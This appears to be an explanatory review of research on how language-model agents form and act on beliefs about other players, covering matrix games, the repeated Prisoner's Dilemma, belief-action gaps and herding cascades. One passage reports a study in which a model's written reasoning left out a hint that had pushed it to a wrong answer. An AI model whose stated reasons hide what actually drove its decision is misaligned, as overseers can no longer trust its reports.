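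The coefficient is the correlation, over many games, between the changes an agent made to its beliefs and the changes it should have made. Correlation ignores scale, so an agent that always changed its beliefs exactly half as much as it should would still score 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating the two sets of changes, which would be 0.5 for that agent and 1 for an ideal one. Both numbers measure only changes in belief, so an agent that began confident in a false belief and then updated perfectly would score 1 on each.

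In the early rounds of the matrix games, the models' decoded beliefs had much higher coefficients than their stated beliefs. Both coefficients fell as the game went on, and by round 10 the one for decoded beliefs was less than half its initial value. Llama's slope began close to 1 and then dropped below it, which means the model came to under-react to new moves. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar but slower decline.

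A possible cause, which nobody seems to have tested, is that the models track how often the opponent plays A but not how many rounds they have seen. Six A's in ten rounds and sixty in a hundred give the same frequency, although the longer record is much stronger evidence. Each new move also changes the frequency by less than the one before, so a belief based on frequency alone would change less and less.

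Under-reacting in round 10 does little harm if the opponent's strategy is fixed and the earlier rounds have already revealed most of it. It would do more harm if the opponent changed strategy halfway through.

Imran and colleagues had already found under-updating outside games. They tested how a statement about someone's tastes changed a model's guess about, for example, that person's favourite author. The ten models in their main comparison had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48. They caution that the probabilities a model gives to words may not be the beliefs it acts on, and the models were small and lacked the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant.

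Other models update too much, so under-reacting to evidence is not a general rule for language models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a sequence of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one, a task much like predicting an opponent with a fixed random strategy. After seven heads in ten flips, a reasoner who began with no idea of the coin's bias should give heads a probability of 67%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%.

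### When tit-for-tat looks like constant defection

The open models in the matrix games had to answer immediately, but with a reasoning model, researchers can track how a belief changes from sentence to sentence. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert et al., 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model.

The model played 250 thirty-round games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, fifty against each of five opponents. In each round, both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. One opponent always cooperates, one always defects, and one chooses at random. The other two are tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the model defects once and then defects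 in every remaining round.

The prompt showed the last ten rounds and stated that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round, but it did not name the opponent's strategy. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked which of the five strategies the opponent was using. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, and did the same for its choice between cooperating and defecting.

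| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Point in the reasoning where belief settled (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 29% |
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 40% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 67% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 88% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Reasoning helped greatly against the opponent that always cooperates but hardly at all against tit-for-tat, which the model increasingly mistook for an opponent that always defects.

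A model sometimes cannot tell whether an opponent is playing tit-for-tat or always defects, because its prompt shows only the last ten rounds. Suppose the model cooperates for seven rounds and defects from round 8 onwards. Tit-for-tat copies it and defects from round 9 onwards. By round 19, the ten rounds in the prompt are all mutual defection, exactly as they would be if the opponent always defected. The prompt no longer includes the eight rounds in which the opponent cooperated, which would rule out that strategy. Each new round of mutual defection is equally likely under both strategies, so it should not change the log odds between them.

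Grim trigger would have made the same moves as tit-for-tat, so even the full history wouldn't help the model tell them apart. Once the model has started defecting, it can distinguish them only by cooperating again and seeing whether the opponent cooperates in return.

Das and Dube acknowledge that a model can reason correctly from the evidence and still assign a low probability to the true opponent. Their accuracy figures still count such rounds as failures, so 51% understates how well the model used the evidence it had. It would be fairer to compare the model's accuracy with that of an ideal reasoner given the same ten rounds.

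The ten-round window can't explain every mistake. Until round 11, the prompt includes the opponent's opening move, and a cooperative opening rules out an opponent that always defects. Yet the model's average probability for tit-for-tat was only 0.56 in rounds 1 to 10, then fell to 0.48 in the next ten rounds and 0.43 in the last ten. Some of the early uncertainty was reasonable, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant cooperation look identical until the model defects.

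Ambiguity also changes the best response. Consider an agent in round 19 that gives equal weight to tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection. It could cooperate once, defect in the next round while it sees how the opponent responds, and return to cooperation for good if the opponent cooperated. The agent loses 1 point if the opponent is not playing tit-for-tat and gains about 3.6 points on average if it is, given the 70% chance of each further round. The test is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 22%, and here it is 33%. An agent that is certain it faces constant defection will never try the test, so it won't find out if it is wrong.

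*Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in how a model interprets evidence from bias in which evidence it seeks. An agent stuck in mutual defection may interpret its record correctly but fail to produce any evidence that could change its prediction.

Giving an agent a longer record does not always help. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in four games where cooperation is beneficial in the long run. Cooperation declined with a longer visible history in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. For gpt-oss-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with eighty. Replacing the history with an invented record of cooperation, while keeping the prompt the same length, restored much of the cooperation, so length alone does not explain the decline. A longer record can preserve the friendly opening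 but also include dozens of later defections. The agents may not have misread anything, since an opponent with a long record of defection may well defect again.

### Right answers that did not last

In many of the rounds the model got wrong, its reasoning included the right answer but later dropped it. This happened in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds in which the model misidentified the opponent.

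In round 10 of one game, for example, the probability of tit-for-tat jumped close to 1 and collapsed twice. It returned to 1 around sentence 50 and stayed there until sentence 67, where the model revisited its own defection in round 3. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat had vanished and the probability of defecting had begun to rise. The short window did not cause this, because the prompt still contained every earlier round.

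The 94.6% figure probably overstates how close the model came to the truth. The model answered tit-for-tat in about half of the rounds before it had done any reasoning, so some of the correct beliefs it dropped may have been only first guesses. A belief that swings between 0 and 1 will also sometimes pass through the right answer. It would help to know how many of the rounds that ended with the right answer had included a wrong one earlier.

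Rereading the history seems to have been part of the trouble. Against the opponents that always cooperate or always defect, the model used about 31% of its sentences to identify the strategy. In more ambiguous games that share halved, while backtracking and reciting earlier rounds took up 46% of the sentences by the middle of the game and 50% late in the game. Das and Dube argue that this pushed the remaining reasoning steps towards the end and led to rash decisions.

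The model expressed confusion less often in later rounds, and its confidence rose whether or not its belief was right. Das and Dube describe this as premature commitment, meaning that the model settles on a hypothesis too early and rarely reconsiders it. Since each new prompt contains only past moves, a mistaken belief in round 12 can affect round 13 only through the move it led to. If that move was a defection, a tit-for-tat opponent defects in return, and the next prompt contains more apparent evidence that the opponent always defects.

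*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes testing whether a model is clinging to a belief by checking whether its current leaning predicts which way the belief will move next. If it does, the model is favouring what it already thinks. An ideal reasoner's next change of belief is unpredictable, because its current belief should already account for anything that could predict the change. This test is stricter than looking for rising confidence, since a good reasoner also becomes more confident as evidence comes in.

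Results from other tasks differ on how common premature commitment is. *DERELAB* (2026), which tested how models revise conclusions when they meet exceptions to a rule, found a significant bias towards earlier beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. The bias nearly disappeared in Qwen3-32B when it reasoned at length before answering. Models that chose a series of experiments in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) made the opposite mistake, overwriting most of their initial belief after the first batch of results. Premature commitment may therefore be specific to games like this one, where the agent's own moves help create the evidence.

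### What the written reasoning can reveal

Within a round, the model generally settled on a belief before it settled on a move. The belief reached its final value 29% to 88% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the opponent, while the move typically wasn't settled until 98% of the way through. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than changes in the intended move predicted later changes in belief. In round 14 of one game against the opponent that always cooperates, the belief stabilized around sentence 34, and within about five sentences the model had switched to defecting, which is the best response.

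This order is consistent with the belief guiding the move, but it doesn't prove it. The prompt told the model to think about "what your opponent is likely to do and what action best serves" its interests, so the model may have been following the order of its instructions. The measurement also interrupts the model with a list of five strategies that it had not seen while playing, so it may have formed some of the recorded beliefs only when asked.

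Das and Dube tested cause and effect more directly by deleting one sentence at a time from a finished piece of reasoning, leaving the rest unchanged, and measuring how much the model's predictions of the later words shifted. They counted a later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if the shift was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart. In the round 14 example, deleting the sentence that first described the opponent as consistently cooperative shifted the model's predictions of later sentences about who the opponent was.

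If deleting a sentence shifts the model's predictions a lot, the sentence influenced them. A small shift is harder to interpret, because another sentence may contain the same information. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study of which reasoning steps matter, lists this problem among the limits of its own methods. The deletion test also leaves the later sentences in place, even though the model might have written something quite different there if it had never written the deleted sentence.

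Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, recommend that after part of a model's reasoning is changed, the model should write the rest again many times from that point. They found that models often bring back an idea after it is removed, and that sentences inserted from elsewhere have small, unstable effects on decisions. They also gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. In the examples they selected, the hint gradually pushed the reasoning towards that answer, but the model never mentioned the hint. The reasons a model writes down can therefore leave out something that influenced its decision.

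Das and Dube looked for influences on a model's moves that it did not write down. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce. In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, the lens detected "exploit" 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote it, and the model then defected. Across all 250 games, they counted a word as present if it ranked among the top twenty candidates at any position in a stretch of reasoning, which gave each word many chances to be counted. A word's presence therefore suggests that the idea was available to the model, but not that it changed the move.

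Resampling could help explain why the model abandoned these beliefs. In the round 10 example, researchers could restart the reasoning just before sentence 67 a hundred times and count how often the model gave up on tit-for-tat again. If it nearly always did, the cause would be in the record or the earlier reasoning. If it rarely did, the reference to round 3 would have been due to chance, and a majority vote over several attempts might correct the error.

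## Do agents act on what they predict?

An agent has a belief-action gap when it doesn't take the action its own prediction implies. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most tests of language models miss this failure because they measure whether a model can predict what someone else will think or do, but not whether it uses that prediction. Theory of mind is the ability to work out other people's mental states. Riemer and colleagues call predicting a partner *literal* theory of mind and adapting to a partner *functional* theory of mind.

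They measure the literal kind by the distance between the partner's actual moves and the predicted ones:

Loss = D(φ(actual moves), φ(predicted moves))

D can be any distance measure and φ can be any description of the moves, so the definition also covers predictions about the intentions or emotions behind the moves. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

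They measure the functional kind by regret over a game of T rounds:

Regret = Σ (bₜ − rₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

Here rₜ is the agent's payoff in round t, and bₜ is what the best strategy against this partner would have earned in that round. If the partner never reacts, this is the regret from the road example, added up over the rounds. If the partner reacts, the comparison is with the best long-run plan.

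Loss doesn't determine regret, even for an agent that always acts on its predictions. In the traffic game, a driver who expects five of the others on the upper road when eight turn up is badly wrong but still picks the better road, while a driver who expects eight when nine turn up is almost right but picks the worse one. Riemer and colleagues therefore also calculated the regret of an imaginary agent that best-responded to every one of the model's predictions. A model whose actual regret is much higher than this agent's has a belief-action gap.

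### An opponent that always plays Rock

In the simplest experiment, models played Rock, Paper, Scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same choice every time. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays Rock, playing Paper earns 1 point every round. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often and so averages 0, a regret of 1 point per round.

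Llama-2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves. Acting on a wrong prediction loses 1 or 2 points, or 1.5 on average, so if the model had acted on all its predictions, its regret would have been 3.2% × 1.5, or 0.048 per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, or about 97 points over 100 rounds, and wrong predictions could account for only about five of those points. A simple learning algorithm that had to discover the payoffs by trial and error had a regret of 0.083.

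Some of this contrast comes from how Riemer and colleagues prompted the model for predictions and for moves. To get a prediction, they listed identically worded sentences about what the other player chose in earlier rounds, then had the model complete the next one. When dozens of those sentences end in Rock, a model trained to continue text will write Rock again whether or not it represents an opponent. To choose Paper, the model must also work out which move beats Rock. The prompt also listed the scores without telling the model to aim for a high one. The versions of Llama-2 with extra training as chat assistants predicted slightly worse and played slightly better, which fits this explanation.

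### Could random play be a sensible hedge?

The Nash equilibrium of Rock, Paper, Scissors is to choose each move with probability one third, which no opponent can exploit. The prompt did not rule out a change in the opponent's strategy, so Llama-2's play may have been a precaution.

Riemer and colleagues reply that equilibrium play protects against the worst possible opponent and ignores the actual one. They accept that this is the right approach in a closed system of AI agents that all play optimally. But deployed agents deal with people and with flawed agents, and there it forgoes whatever a better reading of the partner would earn. (They add that people probably won't want an agent to adapt to them this well when the two sides are adversaries.)

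A cautious player also doesn't have to give up nearly this many points. It could choose Paper until the opponent plays something other than Rock, then randomise for the rest of the game. This earns a point for every round in which the opponent keeps playing Rock. Compared with randomising throughout, it risks losing at most one point, which is too small a risk to justify giving up 97 points.

An agent also has no reason to hedge when it knows the opponent's move. Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model, in the prompt what its opponent was about to do. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was still 0.238, and 0.153 when the prompt also asked it to maximise its points.

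The failure is easier to see in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game with two options. If both players choose the first option, the agent earns 10 points and its partner 7. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. An agent that knows its partner's choice only has to repeat it. Llama-3's regret was 1.343 points per round, and a mismatch loses the agent 8.5 points on average, so it failed to repeat the choice in roughly one round in six. When the prompt asked it to maximise its points, it failed in about one round in eleven.

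When a further version of the Rock, Paper, Scissors prompt left out the history of earlier rounds, Llama-3's regret rose to 1.275. It lost more often than it won, even though the prompt contained both the rules and the opponent's next move. When another version kept the history but left out the rules, its regret was only 0.103. The model seems to have been repeating what had worked before instead of figuring out a reply to the move it had been told was coming.

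### Playing well without predicting well

The gap in Rock, Paper, Scissors shrank or reversed in the later models. The table shows results against opponents that never changed their move.

| Model and prompt | Moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Mistral Large 2, answering directly | 91.1% | 0.133 | 0.181 |
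| Mistral Large 2, shown its own prediction | 94.6% | 0.081 | 0.126 |
| Llama-3 70B, answering directly | 72.4% | 0.414 | 0.444 |
| Llama-3 70B, thinking step by step | 39.3% | 0.911 | 0.213 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| *Simple learning algorithm* | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

When Llama-3 answered directly, it played about as well as its predictions allowed, but when it reasoned step by step first, it played much better than its predictions could account for. The DeepSeek reasoning model had the lowest regret in the table even though it mispredicted more than a third of the moves. Riemer and colleagues call this mismatch between prediction and play bizarre and unique to the reasoning model, but Llama-3 also shows it when it reasons step by step.

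One explanation is that an agent doesn't need a prediction to beat an opponent that never changes. Reinforcement learning is enough, because Paper has won every time and the agent can play it again. The wording of the step-by-step prediction prompt may also have lowered the scores. The model was asked which option the other player had chosen and then told to "choose the best action", which is a different task. The DeepSeek model also had an advantage because it saw the words Rock, Paper and Scissors and could rely on knowing the game, whereas Llama-3 and Mistral Large 2 saw the letters J, F and B.

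Riemer and colleagues also tested agents against partners that react to their moves, where an agent that repeats whatever worked before should do badly. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the partner always played the move that beats the agent's previous one. The DeepSeek model predicted only 38.6% of these moves and had a regret of 0.906, both close to random, so in this game it failed at prediction as well as action. In the Battle of the Sexes, the partner copied the agent's previous choice, so an agent that sticks with one option soon coordinates every time. The model's regret there was only 0.045.

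Riemer and colleagues report a regret of 4.789 for the same model in the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. That figure must be wrong, because with their payoffs even constant defection loses only about 3 points a round. Llama-3's regret of 2.4 to 2.8, depending on the prompt, is below that limit but close to it.

Showing a model its own prediction before it chose an action sometimes helped. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it lowered Mistral Large 2's regret from 0.181 to 0.126. But in the Battle of the Sexes, one version of this prompt raised Llama-3's regret from 1.391 to 3.437, while matching the predictions it was shown would have lowered it to 0.795. In Riemer and colleagues' results, the gap between prediction and action therefore differed between models. Llama-2 made good predictions but didn't act on them, Llama-3 had trouble with the payoffs even when it had the correct prediction,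 and the DeepSeek model did well where it didn't need to predict.

### What the decoded beliefs were worth

In the matrix games from the last section, Sobotka and colleagues could compare a model's choice with both the belief it stated and the belief they decoded from its hidden states. Finding the best response to a belief takes a short calculation. Suppose action A earns 2 points if the opponent plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 6 and 5 points in the same two cases. An agent that gives the opponent a 28% chance of playing A should expect 0.28 × 2 + 0.72 × 8 = 6.32 points from A and 0.28 × 6 + 0.72 × 5 = 5.28 points from B, so A is the best response. If the chance is 63%, B is better, with an expected 5.63 points against 4.22 for A.

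Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation for 1,000 games per model. For all three open models, the best response to the decoded belief had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

The 95% is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers scored each model on the probabilities it gave to A and B. A model that gave the better action a probability of 90% would still count as beaten, though by a small margin, because a best response chooses that action every time. The figure therefore mostly measures how often the decoded belief pointed to the better action.

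Llama lost much of the available payoff by not best-responding to its decoded belief. Its own play covered 34.4% of the distance from random choice to the best possible payoff. Best-responding to that belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement, bringing the total to about 97.5%. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored only the model's most likely action instead of its probabilities.

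Some of that loss has nothing to do with beliefs, however. The researchers drew every payoff at random between 0 and 10, and in half of such games, on average, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, action B earns 9.6 and action A earns 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and they earn 7.9 and 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model that picks A here has failed to compare two pairs of numbers, much like the drivers who stayed off the bridge. It doesn't need a belief about the opponent to choose correctly. Separating the games with such an action from the rest would show how much of the loss comes from models failing to act on their beliefs.

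### A preference for the letter A

Sobotka and colleagues found that one cause of the bad choices was a bias toward the letter A, which has nothing to do with the opponent. When A was the best response to Llama's decoded belief, the model often gave it a probability above 90%. When B was the best response, its probability was much lower and varied widely from game to game. The researchers listed B first to check whether the bias was just toward the first option, but the extra probability stayed with A.

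This bias could account for much of Llama's poor performance. Suppose a model chooses the better action 95% of the time when it is called A and 40% of the time when it is called B. If the better action is called A as often as B, the model chooses correctly 67.5% of the time, which is 35% of the way from random choice to perfect play. I made up those two probabilities, and some real mistakes matter more than others, but the result is close to Llama's 34.4%. Sobotka and colleagues say only that the bias partly explains the suboptimal play.

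GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, leaned towards B instead. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before choosing, mostly lost the bias. Riemer and colleagues found that the names of actions also matter in longer games. Familiar names such as Rock and Paper often helped models in the early rounds but made them play worse later.

### Changing the belief to see whether the action changes

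If a model uses the belief that a probe decodes, changing that belief inside the model should change its choices. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by steering the model. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden states while the model was running. These weights mark a direction along which the estimate of the opponent's strategy rises or falls, so adding them pushed the decoded belief towards a different strategy. They then compared the model's choices with those it made when its history came from an opponent that actually had that strategy.

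Steering moved the choices closer to that target in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in the card game, the rate was about 50%. The decoded belief therefore only slightly influences what the models do in matrix games.

Steering can have a weak effect even if the model acts on its belief, because steering leaves the prompt unchanged. In Llama, the probe for the opponent's strategy used activations from the tenth of 80 layers, and later layers can still attend to the true record in the prompt, which contradicts the altered belief.

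The researchers also added the decoded belief to the prompt. This changed the models' choices a lot but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. A likely reason is that the prompt contained the probabilities but not the expected payoffs, and the model still had no space to calculate them before answering. Llama-3 had the same difficulty when it knew the opponent's exact move. Adding the belief made Llama 3.1 more willing to choose B when B was the best response. If Llama 3.1 also became less willing to choose A when A was best, the gains and losses could have cancelled out.

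### Does the decoded belief belong to the model?

The decoded belief may not guide the model's choice at all. Sobotka and colleagues answer that their payoff comparison doesn't depend on whether it does. Just before the model chose, its hidden states held the information in a form available to every later part of the network, and the model would have earned more by using it. If the choice depends on some other, poorer representation, they count that as one possible cause of the gap.

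That defence of the payoff result is fair, but it makes the claim weaker than the name suggests. The result shows that the models waste useful information, but it doesn't show that they act against their beliefs. The better evidence for that stronger claim is that best-responding to the models' stated beliefs also did better than their own play. However, the models stated those beliefs in reply to a separate question, and they may not have formed them when they were only choosing a letter.

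When the prompt described the opponent's two possible types only by their payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, although its hidden states revealed least about which type it faced. This may not show that models can choose well without a belief about the opponent's type. In the mixed equilibrium that those payoffs imply, the opponent's strategy makes A and B earn the same on average. If the opponent plays that strategy, either letter is a best response, and the 94% may reflect only how the scoring program broke ties.

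GPT-5.4 mini had almost no gap between its stated beliefs and its actions in the two-action games. Best-responding to its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of them, compared with 28.1% of the three-action games. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the gap returns in slightly more complex games. The three-action games are also a better test of whether a model acts on its prediction, because fewer of them have an action that is best whatever the opponent does. With random payoffs, a ninth of three-action games have one, compared with half of two-action games.

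### Knowing what a partner knows

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same gap in a setting closer to everyday cooperation. Two to four agents share a simulated house and must complete a task, such as putting a picture frame in the right cabinet. Each agent knows things the others don't, some can't enter certain rooms, and all can send only a few messages. At the end, each agent answers a question about what another agent knows. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so that failures wouldn't come from trouble moving around the house.

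On the hard tasks, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro, averaged 45% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues emphasise a completion rate of 0%, which means that no model completed any of these tasks three times out of three. That rate is not comparable with the 45%, which is an average over single attempts. The table uses the same standard for both measures and averages over the seven models.

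| Tasks and standard of success | Belief questions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks, single attempts | 19% | 19% |
| Standard tasks, all three attempts | 6% | 6% |
| Hard tasks, single attempts | 45% | 5% |
| Hard tasks, all three attempts | 16% | 0% |

The gap is large on the hard tasks by either measure, but there is no average gap on the standard tasks. Gemini Flash even completed 42.5% of the standard tasks while answering only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly.

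The way Juneja and colleagues made the hard tasks probably explains part of the difference. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. That favours tasks that are hard to complete, but not ones with hard belief questions. The belief questions seem to have become easier, as DeepSeek-v3.2's score on them rose from 0% to 37%. The results are also less precise than the benchmark's 300 tasks suggest, since the reported percentages correspond to 40 tasks in each set.

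Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In eight, an agent did its part but never told the teammate who needed to know. The missing message can't fully explain those eight failures, because a task counts as complete once every object is in the right place or state, whatever the agents know.

The picture-frame task is a clearer case. One agent knew that the frame belonged on cabinet 43, but it spent the first fifteen turns on other jobs. A second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third agent there with the frame. By the time the first agent mentioned the right cabinet, on turn 16, the third agent had no messages left and the episode was nearly over. The first agent may have known that its partners lacked this information without telling them, or it may not have considered what they knew until too late. The belief questions can't show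 which happened, because the agents answer them only after the task has ended.

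## When do agents follow the crowd, and when is that a mistake?

Unlike the drivers in the traffic game, other agents often have useful information, and their choices can reveal some of it. Copying them can then be the best response, even when an agent's own evidence favors a different choice.

Two papers from 1992 explain when people follow the crowd: *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, by Banerjee, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants, A and B, one of which is better. Each person has a private tip, or signal, that is right two times in three. They can see what earlier diners chose but not those diners' tips.

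The first diner follows her tip. The second also follows his tip if it agrees with her choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied, and we can assume he still follows his own tip. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two tips.

Now suppose both chose A, and the third diner has a tip for B. Each tip for A doubles the odds that A is better, so the two choices make them 4 to 1. Her own tip halves them to 2 to 1. A is still the better restaurant with a probability of 67%, so she should ignore her tip and choose A. (If the second diner would have settled a tie by tossing a coin, his choice tells her less, but A still has a probability of 56%.)

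She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the fourth diner learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. This is called an information cascade, and it starts as soon as one restaurant leads by two diners. With tips this accurate, one cascade in five forms at the worse restaurant. Joining is still each diner's best choice, because the cascade is right 80% of the time and a single tip only 67%. But the group ignores most of its tips. A hundred diners who told each other their tips would almost certainly find the better restaurant.

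### Copies that look like evidence

When the tenth diner arrives, nine people have chosen A. Only the first two choices carry information, so the odds in favour of A are still 4 to 1. A diner who treats all nine choices as independent evidence will estimate the odds at 512 to 1.

With an ordinary tip, this error is harmless, since A is the right choice either way. But suppose the tenth diner has a tip for B from a friend who is right nine times in ten. The correct odds are then 9 to 4 in favour of B. A diner who treats the copied choices as independent evidence will instead think A is about 57 times as likely as B to be the better restaurant, and will join the queue for A, prolonging a cascade that the tip was strong enough to break.

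Even when language-model agents don't copy each other, their evidence can be less independent than it seems. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents may make the same mistake because they share a model, a set of documents or a tool. It also found signs that most models take at least some kinds of shared evidence into account.

### Three ways to end up in a crowd

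An agent can defer to a crowd because the crowd probably knows something. Psychologists call this informational influence. An agent that does this well follows others more readily when they are more reliable, and less readily when its own evidence is strong.

An agent can also follow the crowd when the crowd's choice gives it no new information. People may do this to win approval, which psychologists call normative influence. A language model could do it simply because of a pattern in its training text.

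Finally, an agent can join a crowd in a game that penalises crowds, like the driver who expected others to leave a busy road and then left with them. That driver may not have been imitating anyone, and agents that all choose the same road because they reason alike are not imitating each other either. Joining the crowd is still a mistake because it lowers the agent's payoff, and taking the crowded road out of habit would lower it just as much.

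Researchers can detect deference by varying how reliable the other agents are. They can detect conformity without a reason by changing something irrelevant to the answer and checking whether the agent's choice changes. They can detect the error in a crowded game only if choices have payoffs.

### When the prompt states how reliable the others are

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models on a problem very similar to the restaurant example. In the medical version, an agent chose between two diagnoses. It had one symptom that pointed to the right disease two times in three, and the opinions of one to three colleagues, each of whom was right just as often.

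The models usually deferred to their colleagues when the evidence justified it. When the evidence favoured one disease by 2 to 1, as when two colleagues contradict the agent's symptom, the models chose the likelier disease 94% of the time. With stronger evidence, they did so 99% to 100% of the time.

In a legal version, where every piece of evidence was right only 55% of the time, the models instead seemed to give their colleagues' opinions too much weight and their own evidence too little. The researchers estimated these weights at about 1.55 and 0.81, where 1 is correct. They call this a "normative-like" shift towards the crowd under high uncertainty.

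The effect is smaller than it sounds. One colleague's opinion should raise the probability of an answer from 50% to 55%, and a weight of 1.55 would raise it to about 58%. These weights would also never lead an agent to the less likely answer in this experiment. Each colleague was exactly as reliable as the agent's own evidence, so the extra weight could change a choice only when the evidence was tied, and then both answers are equally good. (In ties, the models sided with their own evidence 40% of the time in the legal version and 54% in the medical one.)

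The prompt also described the colleagues' accuracy as how often they would be right without other information. None of the colleagues were copying, so the experiment couldn't test whether models give less weight to copied choices.

### Forty-eight unknown songs

In a real cascade, the agents themselves produce the crowd. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues created such crowds in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download songs by unknown bands.

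The agents chose among 48 songs newly generated by AI. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate "worlds", for a total of 168,480 agents:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no information about the others' choices.
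- In eight weak-influence worlds, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the songs in random order.
- In eight strong-influence worlds, 720 agents each saw the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top.

The independent world shows what a model's agents like when left alone. To measure how far the other worlds moved away from it, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

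D = Σ p(i) × log (p(i) ÷ q(i)), summed over all songs i

Here p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations in an influence world, and q(i) is its share in the independent world. If the shares are identical, D is 0. If a crowd spread its recommendations evenly over 48 songs in the independent world and evenly over only 15 of those songs in the influence world, D would be about 1.16.

Under strong influence, the 13 models averaged 1.19, about four times the figure for the people in Music Lab. Under weak influence, they averaged about nine times the human figure. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the result for Gemma 3 4B, a very small Google model, was more than eight times that figure.

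The crowds were also unpredictable. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds with the same model and the same songs, which is more than the average song's share of 2.1%. When agents chose independently, the average difference was 0.3 points.

A song's popularity in an influence world depended a lot on which agents went first. The table shows how well that popularity correlated with two possible predictors, the song's share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

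| Predictor and type of world | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| First 30 agents, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Independent world, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 agents, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Gemma 3 4B was the most extreme case. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with everyone else's, while choices in the independent world had a correlation of only 0.118.

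The reasoning models' 0.88 is harder to interpret. Their agents concentrated on the same songs much more than people did even in the independent world, so the first 30 agents' choices would have predicted the rest fairly well without any influence. A fair baseline would be how well the first 30 agents' choices in the independent world predict those of later agents.

### Crowds that didn't correct themselves

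If people like a song enough, it can recover from a bad start. For Music Lab, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

The language-model populations showed no such pattern. Some worlds moved closer to the independent ranking and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. This is less worrying for GPT-5 than for Gemma 3 4B, because GPT-5 populations stayed closer to their independent ranking and had less to correct. The worlds also ended after 720 agents, and some might have moved back toward the independent ranking if they had run longer.

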